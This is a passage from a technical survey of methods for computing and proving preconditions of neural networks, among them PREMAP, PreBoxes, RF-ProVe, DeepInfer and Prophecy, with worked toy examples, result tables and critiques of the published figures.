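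At each step, PREMAP takes the part with the largest estimated gap between the preimage and the region found so far. It tries halving this part along each input and keeps the split expected to give the most volume. The result is a union of separate polytopes (flat-sided regions). This union is sound at every stage, so the user can stop at any time.

PREMAP can instead split a region along the line where a chosen neuron switches on. For neuron d, that line is 2x1 = 3x2. On one side d is off, which makes the bound exact, and on the other side no input satisfies the postcondition, so this one split recovers the entire preimage in the box.

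The choice of neuron matters, however. Zhang and colleagues prefer the neuron that divides the region most evenly, which in our box is c. Splitting on c leaves the bound from step 5 unchanged where c is on, so coverage stays at 7/9 unless we also recompute the range of d. The input to d is negative wherever c is on, so the new range would show that d is off there and make the bound exact.

Recomputing every neuron's range this way would require solving two linear programs per neuron. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using Lagrange multipliers, adjustable terms that add the split's constraint to the other bounds. On one MNIST task, they report average gains in precision of up to 58.6%.

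PREMAP was compared with an exact method by Matoba and Fleuret on a small parking problem. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons and four outputs, and it chooses one of four parking lots from a vehicle's position. For each lot, the exact method took over 51 minutes and returned between 7 and 20 polytopes. PREMAP took just over a second and returned three or four polytopes that covered between 92% and 96% of the preimage.

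If PREMAP keeps splitting on neurons until none can switch within a region, the network is linear on each region and no approximation error remains. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that, given enough time, PREMAP can determine whether at least a given share of a box satisfies the postcondition. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Images and small patches

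Splitting on inputs isn't feasible for images. Halving the range of each pixel once would divide the input space of an MNIST network into 2^784 boxes. Splitting on neurons avoids this, but convolutional networks have so many neurons that PREMAP scales poorly to them.

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) extends PREMAP to these networks. The new version, PREMAP2, computes tighter bounds after each split, improves how it selects neurons and adapts the number of random samples. On control tasks, it runs at least ten times faster than PREMAP.

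One application of PREMAP2 concerns stickers or patches of sunlight that cover part of a traffic sign. All the pixels of an image are fixed except those in a small square, which can take any colours. The preimage is the set of patterns in the square for which the network still gives the right class. Within a time limit, PREMAP2 completed three times as many of the non-trivial cases as PREMAP. Each result describes only one image with a patch in one place, so it falls far short of a condition for traffic signs in general.

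### Building conditions from boxes

A polytope with sloping sides can fit a preimage closely, but its inequalities mix several inputs. A box is easier to read because it gives each input its own range, such as "distance between 500 and 900 metres". *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses unions of boxes as preconditions. Its tool, PreBoxes, generates candidates and checks them with a neural network verifier.

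PreBoxes first adds layers to the network that turn the postcondition into a single number, positive where the postcondition holds and negative where it fails. If one requirement holds when u > 0 and another when v > 0, both hold when the smaller of u and v is positive, and at least one holds when the larger is positive. The postcondition can therefore combine linear inequalities with both "and" and "or", whereas PREMAP's postconditions allow only "and".

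The tool then divides the input domain into small boxes and samples points along the edges of each one. A box becomes a candidate if all its sampled points are positive, since a single negative point means the box as a whole can't be a precondition. The tool samples the edges because the modified network's output changes continuously, so a boundary between positive and negative regions that passes through a box must also cross its edge. This sampling would miss a pocket of violations that lies entirely inside a box, so the candidates still need a proof.

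Before the proof, PreBoxes merges neighbouring candidates into larger boxes. This reduces the number of calls to the verifier and shortens the resulting condition. If the verifier rejects a candidate or can't decide, the tool splits the candidate and tries again. It can also cut out a small box around a known counterexample, because other counterexamples are often close by.

Liu and colleagues evaluated PreBoxes on more than 20 networks and 23 properties from four benchmarks. They report that it generally finds weaker preconditions than the three methods they compared it with, including an earlier version of PREMAP. They also applied it to ACAS Xu without fixing any inputs in advance, and to networks that use activation functions other than ReLU. PreBoxes works with any network the verifier can handle, because its search for candidates only requires running the network.

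Boxes fit sloping boundaries poorly. Within our example box, a single sloping inequality describes the preimage exactly, but the largest box inside the preimage, where x2 is below 3/14, covers only two thirds of it. A staircase of four boxes covers 92%, and covering 99% takes 34 boxes.

### Randomised trees and statistical guarantees

RF-ProVe, the method in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026), also returns unions of boxes, but it replaces the proof with a statistical test. It runs the network on 20,000 random inputs and records whether each output satisfies the postcondition. It then trains many shallow decision trees on random subsets of these results. Each path through a tree describes a box, and RF-ProVe keeps the boxes in which every training input produced an output that satisfies the postcondition.

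Boxes from decision trees can be pure by chance, as the mined activation patterns were, so RF-ProVe tests each box on n new random inputs. It accepts the box only if all n satisfy the postcondition. If the true share of good inputs in the box is below R, the probability that all n pass is less than R^n. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, we need n ≥ ln δ / ln R. Marzari and colleagues chose R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which requires 1,379 inputs per box.

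A box that passes can still violate the property in up to 0.5% of its volume. The 0.1% risk of accepting a box below the required purity applies to each box separately, so if RF-ProVe tested 1,000 such boxes, it could accept one on average. Keeping the total risk for 1,000 boxes at 0.1% would take about twice as many inputs per box, which is still practical. Another weakness is that RF-ProVe skips the new test when a box already contains enough training inputs. Those inputs aren't independent evidence, because the trees chose the box based on how good they were.

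Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower limit on coverage, but only under the strong assumptions that the preimage consists of boxes that aren't too narrow and that the training set is large enough to place many inputs in every cell of a fine grid. With their settings (trees of depth five), the theorem requires more than 44,000 training inputs for a network with one input and more than 1.4 million for a network with two. They used 20,000, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the coverage they report, which they measured on random samples.

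The results are still impressive. The table compares them with PREMAP's on a vertical collision-avoidance system for aircraft (VCAS) and three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and steering an aircraft back into formation. The target coverage was 90% for VCAS and the formation task, and 75% for the other two. "Error" is the share of the returned volume that violates the postcondition.

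| Task | Method | Regions | Coverage | Error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Pole on cart | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| Pole on cart | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
| Spacecraft landing | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| Spacecraft landing | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
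| Aircraft formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Aircraft formation | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

RF-ProVe's advantage is greatest on the formation task, where PREMAP missed the target despite returning over 1,000 regions. Without the test on new inputs, RF-ProVe's error on this task rose from 0.3% to 3.4%, and the number of boxes from 136 to 308.

An error of 0.3% may be acceptable for comparing two controllers, but a safety proof can't rely on a condition that is false for some inputs. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, use similar trees but avoid this problem. They train a network to mark the states from which a controller can keep a vehicle safe. The trees find regions where the network marks states wrongly. The training procedure checks each sampled state exactly before learning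 from it, so a region that also contains correctly marked states only wastes samples. Once the search stops finding mistakes, a solver still has to certify the trained network over the whole state space. Training the network this way shortened certification time across all their benchmarks.

### DeepInfer's layer rules

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) takes an approach that looks much closer to Dijkstra's. Its tool, DeepInfer, works back one layer at a time from a postcondition on the output, which in the experiments is a score of at least 0.95.

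Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, and its output must be at least n. DeepInfer computes a least-squares inverse of W, multiplies it by n and subtracts b to get a lower limit for each of the layer's inputs. For a ReLU layer, it adds a second limit, the inverse multiplied by −b. For a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, it first converts n to ln(n / (1 − n)). Once DeepInfer has processed the first layer, every input feature has its own limit.

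These limits aren't weakest preconditions, and they may not even be sufficient. For a single linear neuron, y = −x, with the postcondition y ≥ 1, the correct precondition is x ≤ −1. The inverse of −1 is −1, so DeepInfer's rule gives x ≥ −1, which admits x = 0, where y = 0 violates the postcondition. Multiplying or dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses its direction, but the rule leaves it unchanged, even though trained networks almost always contain negative weights.

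The rule also replaces one condition on a weighted sum with separate conditions on its parts. For example, it turns x1 + x2 ≥ 1 into x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≥ 0.5. This excludes (2, 0), which satisfies the original inequality.

Even a correct calculation wouldn't show whether a prediction can be trusted. Checking an input against the weakest precondition for "the score is at least 0.95" would give the same answer as reading the score, and a network can give a high score to a wrong prediction.

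DeepInfer uses its limits to predict the network's accuracy, not as a guarantee, so we have to judge its output by how well it performs. It counts how often the validation data violate each feature's limit and uses the average count as a threshold. For new data, it counts how many features have more violations than the threshold and how many don't, and uses these numbers to label a prediction by the network "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain".

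Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 classifiers for four datasets with 8 to 28 features. The networks had 23 to 2,949 neurons. They report that DeepInfer accepted 98% of correct predictions on the more accurate networks, compared with 59% for an earlier tool, SelfChecker. DeepInfer was also about three times as fast.

For safety, the number of wrong predictions the tool catches matters more. One network for diagnosing diabetes made 34 mistakes on 153 patients, and DeepInfer accepted 33 of the wrong predictions. For another, it found no violations and accepted all 153 predictions, although 54 were wrong. It also found no violations for a house-price network that got 147 of 292 predictions wrong. The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places. For a fourth diabetes network, DeepInfer rejects 116 of 153 predictions in one table and accepts all of them in another.

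The strongest evidence in the paper appears to be a correlation of 0.88 between violations and incorrect predictions. But this figure compares totals across all 29 networks, and their datasets differ in size. Each of the twelve networks for bank customers was tested on 2,116 inputs with 28 features, so it produced many more violations and many more mistakes than a network tested on 153 patients. For the bank networks alone, the correlation calculated from the paper's counts is about −0.4. DeepInfer's limits are therefore a heuristic indicator at best, and these results give little reason to rely on them.

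### Matching the method to the inputs and the postcondition

When only two inputs vary, an exact plot is the best choice. It takes seconds, works for any postcondition made of linear inequalities, and lets an engineer see mistakes such as the left turn towards the other aircraft.

For a few inputs and a postcondition such as "this advisory has the highest score", PREMAP with input splitting gives sound conditions with high coverage. If the postcondition contains an "or", you can either run PREMAP on each alternative and combine the results, or give the whole postcondition to PreBoxes. PreBoxes is also the better choice when the network isn't piecewise linear or when people need to read the condition, as long as the preimage's boundaries don't slope too much.

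RF-ProVe is a good option when the sound methods return too many regions or run out of time. Its boxes can also serve as candidates for a verifier, like those of PreBoxes. On the formation task, this would initially take 136 solver calls, and any box the verifier rejected could be split and checked again. Users would have to accept the remaining error only if the solver failed.

For images, a sound condition over pixels is currently realistic only in a small region around one picture, and PREMAP2 is the most suitable tool for this. Marzari and colleagues left image datasets out of their evaluation because boxes over pixels have little meaning for a safety analysis. Activation patterns are better suited to a condition that should cover many images of the same class.

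To guarantee correct predictions, all of these methods still need a description of the true answer for each input, and no such description exists for camera images. One exists for the parking problem, where the first lot is the square with both coordinates between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues can therefore check whether the network chooses the first lot for at least 90% of that square.

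## Checking that a condition is true and measuring what it covers

A solver or a statistical test can show whether a learned condition holds beyond the recorded inputs. A condition that always holds may still cover only a small part of the preimage, so we also need to measure how much of it the condition covers.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

To check whether a condition implies a postcondition, we use a solver to search for an input that satisfies the condition but violates the postcondition. The implication holds if the solver proves that no such input exists, and fails if the solver finds one. If the solver runs out of time first, we do not know whether the implication holds. For the postcondition "the top class is 5", we split the search into nine, one for each other digit that might score higher than 5.

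To check whether "b off" guarantees the postcondition y1 > y2 on the two-input network, the solver searches for an input with x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and y1 ≤ y2. It could return (−1, 0), where y1 = y2.

In their 2019 paper, Gopinath and colleagues use two steps to strengthen a mined pattern after a counterexample:

1. Look at all the recorded inputs that match the pattern. If another neuron in the same layer has the same state on every one of them, add that neuron to the pattern and call the solver again.
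2. If the solver still finds a counterexample, fix every neuron in the layer to its state on a single matching input and try once more. If this fails too, discard the pattern.

In the five-row dataset, neuron b is off for two inputs, (0, −1) and (1, −1). Neuron a is on for both, so the first step turns "b off" into "a on, b off", which is sufficient. Gopinath and colleagues also considered adding the counterexample to the dataset and learning a new tree. This would prevent the same mistake, but it could take many rounds of solver calls.

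Strengthening can make a pattern much narrower. The large layer 5 pattern for "clear of conflict" on ACAS Xu matched 109,417 recorded inputs. The solver could prove it only after both steps, by which point the pattern fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The count of 109,417 is for the original pattern, and the proved one may match far fewer inputs.

Gopinath and colleagues also proved all 3,600 input properties they extracted from this pattern. Each proof took about a minute on average, for a total of around 60 hours of solver time. They extracted these properties from only 1.4% of the inputs in the dataset.

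Failed proofs can also be useful when they yield counterexamples. A counterexample activates the listed neurons in the same way as the inputs that support the pattern, but the network classifies it differently. On MNIST, some counterexamples looked close to ordinary training images, so they point to places where a small change to an image can alter the network's classification.

### Proving a rule inside a box

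The 2025 tool Prophecy narrows the claim before it calls the solver. For the chosen class, it takes the rule with the highest support and collects the training inputs that satisfy it. It then records the lowest and highest value of each input feature over these inputs, and does the same for each neuron in the rule's layer. These ranges define one box in the input space and another in the space of neuron values. Gopinath and colleagues then make up to three attempts with the Marabou solver:

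1. Check every input that lies in the input box and produces neuron values in the layer box.
2. Keep the input box, but fix the layer's neuron values to those of one supporting input.
3. Fix the input to that one supporting input as well.

The third attempt can't fail, because the network is already known to satisfy the postcondition on this input. It proves no more than running the network once would show. A user who reads only that the tool "proved" a rule therefore can't tell whether the result applies to a large region or to one training image. Each attempt checks only the rival classes that earlier attempts haven't ruled out, so the tool may rule out different classes over regions of different sizes.

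Even the first attempt can cover much less than the learned rule. The rule limits some neurons one at a time, and all the supporting inputs satisfy those limits, so the layer box always lies inside the rule. On the two-input network, for example, the pattern "a on, b off" covers an area of 1 in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. But the supporting inputs (0, −1) and (1, −1) limit x1 to between 0 and 1 and fix x2 at −1, so Prophecy would check only a line segment, which has no area.

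Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on an MNIST network whose last two layers have 32 and 10 neurons. Marabou proved the last-layer rule for the digit 5 on the first attempt in 15 seconds. The rule requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 but allows neuron 9 to reach 2,664. If these ten neurons hold the scores for the ten digits, as their number suggests, the limits alone would allow 9 to score higher than 5. The proof would then have to rely on the narrower ranges in the boxes or on how the network computes the scores from the pixels.

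The input box also excludes images that look ordinary to a person. The corner pixels are black in every MNIST training image, so their range is a single value. If one of them changes to even the faintest grey, the image falls outside the box and the proof no longer applies.

For the digit 2, the rule fixes the states of 15 neurons in the 32-neuron layer and has a support of 917 images. On the first attempt, Marabou ruled out the digits 4 to 9 but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes. Within the boxes, the network's top class must therefore be 0, 1, 2 or 3. This might be enough for an application where only confusing a 2 with a 7 would be dangerous. Gopinath and colleagues report no final result for 0, 1 and 3.

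The proved postcondition can also differ from the one used in learning. Prophecy learned these MNIST rules from images that the network classified correctly, but the solver checked only that the network outputs the digit. It couldn't check correctness without a true label for every image in the boxes.

The same problem arose with the model that predicts aerofoil noise. The rule was meant to identify inputs for which the prediction is within 0.192 of the true value. For the proof, Gopinath and colleagues replaced this with the weaker requirement that the prediction be no more than 0.192 below the lowest or above the highest prediction for the supporting training inputs. If those predictions vary widely, a new prediction could meet this requirement and still be far from the true value for its input.

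### Rules with a perfect training record

The *precision* of a rule is the share of the inputs satisfying the rule that also satisfy the postcondition. Its *recall* is its coverage, measured on a dataset. Prophecy keeps only the pure paths of its decision trees, so every rule has a training precision of 100% by construction. On new images, the rules for MNIST and CLIP performed as follows:

| Rule predicts | Training images matched | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
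|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: correctly classified as 5 | 4,332 | 80.86% | 100% | 78.18% |
| MNIST: correctly classified as 2 | 917 | 15.66% | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| MNIST: misclassified | 54 | 50.29% | 80% | 30% |
| CLIP: correct | 277 | 92.33% | 66.99% | 69.00% |
| CLIP: incorrect | 21 | 43.75% | 36.36% | 8.16% |

About one in 19 of the test images that match the rule for the digit 2 is not a correctly classified 2. If the network classified any of these images as a digit other than 2, the rule is false even for the weaker postcondition "the top class is 2", and the rule would have to be narrowed before any solver could prove it.

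The CLIP results are much worse. On the training data, CLIP had misclassified all 21 images that matched the rule for incorrect answers. Judging by the percentages, the rule matched 11 test images, of which CLIP had misclassified four. This is hardly better than picking images at random, since CLIP had misclassified about a third of all the test images.

Gopinath and colleagues tried to improve the CLIP rules by learning four outcomes instead of two: correctly classified cars, misclassified cars, correctly classified trucks, and misclassified trucks. The rules were again perfect on the training images, but their precision on the test images ranged from 20% to 59%.

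### What a clean held-out sample establishes

When a proof isn't feasible, Gopinath and colleagues suggest aiming for a probabilistic guarantee that the postcondition holds with at least a chosen probability among inputs that satisfy the condition. One can test this on *held-out* data, which wasn't used to choose the rule.

RF-ProVe tests its boxes this way, and the same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate of any rule. If we fix a rule and then find no failures among n new inputs that satisfy it, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. With 300 inputs, the limit is about 1%. It would take around three million inputs to show that a rule fails less than once in a million.

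The rule for the digit 5 had no failures on the test images. If Gopinath and colleagues used the standard MNIST test set, the rule's recall of 78.18% corresponds to roughly 690 images, which puts the failure rate below about 0.4%. The solver proved that the network answers 5 for every image in the boxes, however unusual, but not that 5 is the correct answer. The test does check correctness, and it covers the whole learned rule, but its result applies only to images drawn in the same way as the test set. It doesn't extend to handwriting from a different population or to images deliberately chosen to make the network fail.

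The bound also fails if the same data was used to choose the rule. If 1,000 candidate rules each match 20 inputs and have a true failure rate of 20%, each has about a 1.2% chance of showing no failures, so around 12 will look perfect. A learning algorithm that keeps only pure rules will select these. Applying the formula to the same inputs would put their failure rates below 14%, although the true rate for each is 20%.

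The rule for CLIP's incorrect answers matched 21 training images without a failure, so the formula gives a limit of 13% on its failure rate. The rule failed on seven of 11 new images.

Held-out data can lose its value in the same way if an engineer tries many rules on it and keeps those without failures, because the data has become part of the selection process. The engineer then needs either a new set of inputs or, as with RF-ProVe's boxes, a stricter test for each rule.

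### Errors in the solver

A proof is only as reliable as the solver that produced it. Solvers are complex programs, and many of them use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers at every step. In the 2026 edition of the annual competition for neural network verifiers, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Some of the benchmarks exist to expose faulty verifiers, including one whose designers planted counterexamples where standard search methods are unlikely to find them.

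Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, although rounding errors can change the result when the output is very close to the limit. Checking that no counterexample exists is harder, so some verifiers produce a proof that a separate program can check. The proof lists each case the verifier considered, such as "neuron 7 on" and "neuron 7 off". For each final case, it gives multipliers that combine the linear constraints into a contradiction, such as 0 < −1.

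*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier of this kind built on Marabou, the solver that Prophecy uses. More than 99% of its proofs were valid. In one instance it wrongly reported that no counterexample existed, but gaps in the proof marked the cases where the error could have occurred.

This extra assurance takes time. On ACAS Xu, the parallel version of PICID proved 110 properties, and the checker confirmed 98 of the proofs within its time and memory limits. NeuralSAT, a faster verifier whose proofs are less detailed, proved 135 properties, but its own checker confirmed only 58. PICID's proofs also leave out the initial step that simplifies the network and the property, so the checker could miss an error in that step.

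### Measuring coverage

On the two-input network, the pattern "a on, b off" has coverage 7/12 when inputs are spread evenly over the square. If they are spread evenly over only the lower half, where x2 is negative, coverage rises to 2/3. If x2 is always positive, coverage is zero, because a can't then be on while b is off. The pattern is equally sound in all three cases.

Measuring coverage by *volume* gives every part of the input space equal weight, while measuring it by *probability mass* weights each part by how often its inputs occur in use. Recall on a held-out dataset estimates coverage by probability mass if the dataset resembles the inputs the system will encounter.

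Volume is a reasonable measure for a network with a few physical inputs, particularly when nobody knows how often each situation will arise. For images, it is close to meaningless. A box that spans 90% of the range of each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels fills only 0.9^784 of the space, or about 10^−36. The set of images with a black pixel in the top left corner contains every MNIST training image, but it has zero volume because it fixes the value of one pixel.

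Recall avoids this problem, but we have to measure it for the condition that was proved. The 78% test recall for the digit 5 was measured for the learned rule. The proved version also requires every pixel and every neuron in the layer to stay within the ranges seen in training. It still includes all 4,332 supporting training images, because Prophecy set the ranges to include them, but it may exclude some of the test images that match the rule. Prophecy can measure how many inputs fall inside the regions it has proved, and this is the figure to report alongside a proof.

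The size of this loss depends on the number of supporting images. If a new image is drawn in the same way as the 4,332 supporting ones, the chance that a given pixel is brighter than in all of them is at most about 1 in 4,333. Adding this up over 784 pixels, the chance that some pixel is too bright is at most about 18%. With only 54 supporting images, the same calculation gives no useful limit, and most new images might fall outside the box.

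We can increase coverage by combining rules, but the number of proofs grows quickly. For each of the first four layers of the ACAS Xu network, the pure patterns for all five advisories together matched between 65% and 80% of the recorded inputs. Layer 3 had the highest coverage, which required 14,047 patterns. At one minute per proof, checking them all would take nearly ten days of solver time, and the remaining fifth of the inputs would still match no pattern.

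Coverage figures also need a consistency check. For "clear of conflict" in layer 5, Gopinath and colleagues list a total support of 2,237,734, almost six times the number of inputs in the dataset. The paths of a decision tree don't overlap, so the total can't exceed the number of inputs. The totals for the other layers are between 208,136 and 249,771, which suggests that the layer 5 figure has an extra digit.

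### Completing a proof with a partial condition

A condition that covers only part of a region can still help prove a property for the whole region. We prove the property separately for the inputs that satisfy the condition and for those that don't.

For example, suppose we want to prove y1 > y2 on the two-input network whenever x1 is between 0.5 and 1 and x2 is between −1 and 0. We already know that the pattern "a on, b off" guarantees y1 > y2, but it covers only the quarter of this region where x1 + x2 ≤ 0. In the rest of the region, a and b are both on. The input to c is then 0.3x1 − 0.7x2, which is at least 0.15, and the input to d is −0.4x1 + 0.6x2, which is at most −0.2. So c is on and d is off, and y1 > y2 holds here as well.

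Gopinath and colleagues used learned patterns to speed up the proofs of three ACAS Xu properties. Each property gives ranges for the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and requires the advisory "clear of conflict" for every input in those ranges. In all three regions, the large pattern from layer 5 matched more training inputs than any other pattern.

| Property | Training inputs matched | Direct proof | Proof using the pattern |
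|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 of 195 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 5,276 of 7,618 | No result after 12 hours | 1 hour for the covered part; up to 2 hours 10 minutes for the rest |
| 3 | 256 of 441 | About 5 hours | 6 minutes for the covered part; up to 1 hour 30 minutes for the rest |

For property 1, the pattern matched all the relevant training inputs, so Gopinath and colleagues tried to use it as an intermediate step in the proof. They first proved that the pattern implies "clear of conflict", which took 5 minutes and required the strengthened version with 48 of the 50 neurons fixed. They then proved in 2 minutes that every input in the region satisfies this stronger pattern. The pattern's narrowness did not affect the proof because it still covered the whole region.

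For properties 2 and 3, the pattern matched only 69% and 58% of the training inputs in the region. Gopinath and colleagues recorded the neuron states in layers 1 to 5 for each matching input, and had the solver prove the property for each distinct combination of states in parallel. The original layer pattern isn't sufficient for "clear of conflict", so they used it only to choose these cases. A badly chosen pattern could have made the proof slower but not unsound, because the solver still had to prove the property for every case.

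The rest of the region was harder to describe because each combination of neuron states defines a convex set with sloping sides, and the space outside many such sets has a complicated shape. Gopinath and colleagues therefore found a box inside each set, removed these boxes from the region, and divided what remained into parts for the solver to check in parallel. Some inputs inside the convex sets but outside the boxes were checked twice, and no inputs were missed.

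The times for this last step are for the longest single job, so they show how soon a proof could be ready with enough processors, but not whether the method needs less computation in total. For property 3, many parallel jobs of up to an hour and a half could easily add up to more than the 5 hours of a direct proof.

All of these times also come from Reluplex, a solver that newer tools have far surpassed. In the evaluation by Isac and colleagues, NeuralSAT resolved all 180 queries about the ACAS Xu networks, taking 76 seconds on average for the properties it proved. A direct proof is now the better first choice for networks of this size. Splitting the proof with learned patterns makes more sense for larger networks, where direct proofs still run out of time.

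## Putting a condition into terms people can read

A solver can prove that a property holds under a condition that nobody can read. But a person still has to judge whether the guaranteed behaviour is right, and how well they can do that depends on the terms used to state the condition.

The rule that Prophecy learned for the digit 2 requires neurons 12 and 27 of one layer to be on and neurons 13 and 31 to be off, and it fixes the states of eleven other neurons. A reviewer can rerun the proof attempt, count the images that match the rule and look at some of them, but has no grounds for arguing that neuron 13 ought to be on. If the condition consists of pixel ranges, the reviewer can also test an image without running the network. If it is about distance, speed and heading, an aviation specialist can object that the advice the network is guaranteed to give is wrong, because the specialist already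 has views about those quantities. A condition on named features, such as "the centre line is visible", could go straight into a list of operating conditions if the words can be reliably connected to the network.

Translating a condition from one of these vocabularies into another usually loses some of the inputs, the proof, or both.

### Fitting a box inside a pattern

An input property is a list of linear inequalities, each of which may mix all the inputs. To make such properties readable, Gopinath and colleagues look for a box that lies inside the property and gives each input its own range. They find it by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities:

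1. Give each input x_i two unknowns, lo_i and hi_i, for the ends of its range.
2. Write each inequality of the property as a weighted sum of inputs that must not exceed some constant. Within a box, the sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is at hi_i and every input with a negative weight is at lo_i. Substitute these values. If the inequality holds at this worst corner, it holds throughout the box.
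3. Maximise the total width, which is the sum of all the differences hi_i − lo_i. The lowest and highest values among the supporting inputs serve as outer limits.

The box lies inside the input property, so if the property guarantees the postcondition, the box does too.

On the two-input network, the pattern "a on, b off" means x1 − x2 > 0 and x1 + x2 ≤ 0. The substitution turns these into lo1 > hi2 and hi1 + hi2 ≤ 0. If both inputs can range from −1 to 1, the box with the greatest total width, 2, fixes x2 at −1 and lets x1 take any value, so it is a line segment with no area. A box with x1 between −0.5 and 0.5 and x2 between −1 and −0.5 has a total width of only 1.5, but it covers half of the pattern. A linear program can't maximize area directly because area is a product of widths. Linear programs also can't express "strictly greater than", so we have to add a small margin. Otherwise the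 segment includes the corner (−1, −1), where the outputs tie.

For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues give this box for the advisory "clear of conflict":

- distance to the other aircraft: 31,900 to 37,976 feet
- its direction, measured from our own heading: 1.684 to 2.5133 radians (96 to 144 degrees)
- its heading relative to ours: −2.83 radians (−162 degrees)
- our speed: 414.3 to 506.86 feet per second
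- its speed: 300 feet per second

This situation is easy to picture. The other aircraft is six or seven miles away, to one side and behind, and is flying in almost the opposite direction, so the two will soon move apart. Properties found this way were new to domain experts, who validated them.

The experts' approval of the advice doesn't show that the network always gives it. Gopinath and colleagues computed boxes both for the 3,600 input properties they had proved and for patterns with high support that the solver couldn't prove within 12 hours, and they don't specify which kind this box came from. A current solver could probably check quickly whether the network gives the same advice throughout the box, since a box of inputs is the standard form of query.

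Readable conditions also make mistakes easier to spot. The paper's other example, for "strong left" when the other aircraft is 499 feet away, gives an angle a lower limit of −0.314 and an upper limit of −3.14. The limits are in the wrong order, so no angle satisfies both. A reader can see this at once and guess the correction, but could hardly do the same for a misprint in a list of neurons.

However, the boxes are narrow. The one above fixes two of the five inputs to single values, which real sensor readings would almost never match exactly. Of the 20 other boxes in the paper's appendix, 16 fix the other aircraft's heading, at least to the two decimals printed, and only two allow a range for every input. The outer limits may explain some of this, since an input with the same value in all the supporting data can't vary in the box. Maximising total width can also flatten a box, as it did in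 the toy example. Unless we rescale the inputs first, the total adds feet to radians, so distance affects it far more than direction does.

### Inputs that make no difference

To find a *minimal assignment*, Gopinath and colleagues start from one concrete input that satisfies a property and fix every input variable to its value there. They then free the variables one at a time, as they do with neurons in iterative relaxation, keeping each one free only if a solver can still prove the property. The result can depend on the order in which they try the variables.

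They applied this method to a layer 2 property for "clear of conflict" with a support of about 51,700 inputs. Neither aircraft's speed mattered when the other aircraft was 48,608 feet away, at an angle of −3.14 radians and with a relative heading of −2.83. This is plausible because the other aircraft is directly behind and flying away. The experts confirmed that the property was valid and said they hadn't known of it.

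A minimal assignment shows which quantities don't matter to the network's result at one point. It doesn't show how far the other quantities could change before the speeds began to matter, so it is more useful for answering a question about a particular encounter than for writing a specification.

For MNIST, the same box computation gives a range for each of the 784 pixels. Gopinath and colleagues display these ranges as pictures by setting every pixel to its lowest value, its highest value or a value in between. The pictures look like handwritten digits. Boxes computed from five images that share a layer property show the same digit in different handwriting, which suggests that the property groups images by more than pixel similarity.

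A reviewer who looks at the darkest and brightest images sees only two corners of a box that has up to 2^784 of them. Nothing in the images corresponds to a statement about digits such as "the upper loop is closed", so the reviewer has no general claim to accept or dispute. Translating the pattern from neurons to pixels preserves whatever guarantee it had, but the result is a set of example images, whereas the ACAS Xu boxes could be read as sentences.

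### Explanations with sloping sides

Boxes and minimal assignments treat each input separately, so they lose any relationship between inputs, such as 3x1 > 7x2. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) describes formulas that keep these relationships. A *space explanation* is a formula over the inputs that implies a given class, so it is a precondition for that class.

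Their method uses *Craig interpolation*, a technique from logic. If two formulas A and B contradict each other, an interpolant is a third formula that follows from A, contradicts B and contains only variables that A and B share. Here, A fixes every input to its value in one sample. B describes the network, the permitted input ranges and an output other than the sample's class. The neurons appear only in B, so the interpolant contains only input variables. Because it contradicts B, every permitted input that satisfies it receives the same class as the sample.

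We can follow this by hand for the sample (1, −1) in the two-input network. To show that y1 > y2, we have to deal with three cases:

- If a is off, then x1 − x2 ≤ 0, but the sample has x1 − x2 = 2.
- If b is on, then x1 + x2 > 0, but the sample has x1 + x2 = 0.
- If a is on and b is off, then y1 > y2 for every input, so we need no further condition.

We can exclude the first case by requiring x1 − x2 to be at least its value at the sample, x1 − x2 ≥ 2, or by requiring only what is necessary, x1 − x2 > 0. Both versions exclude the second case with x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Within the square, the stronger version admits only the sample. The weaker version is "a on, b off", the same pattern that relaxation produced.

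Labbaf and colleagues compare five interpolation algorithms of different strengths. The strongest also left every input fixed at its original value. The table shows average results for one of the weaker algorithms on a network that uses 13 medical measurements to classify a patient's heart attack risk as high or low. Here the minimal assignments guarantee the class directly, not through a neuron pattern.

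| Type of explanation | Inputs no longer fixed | Equations and inequalities | Solver calls | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal assignment | 38% | 8.1 | 13 | 0.08 |
| Interval for each input | 79% | 9.3 | 40.4 | 0.53 |
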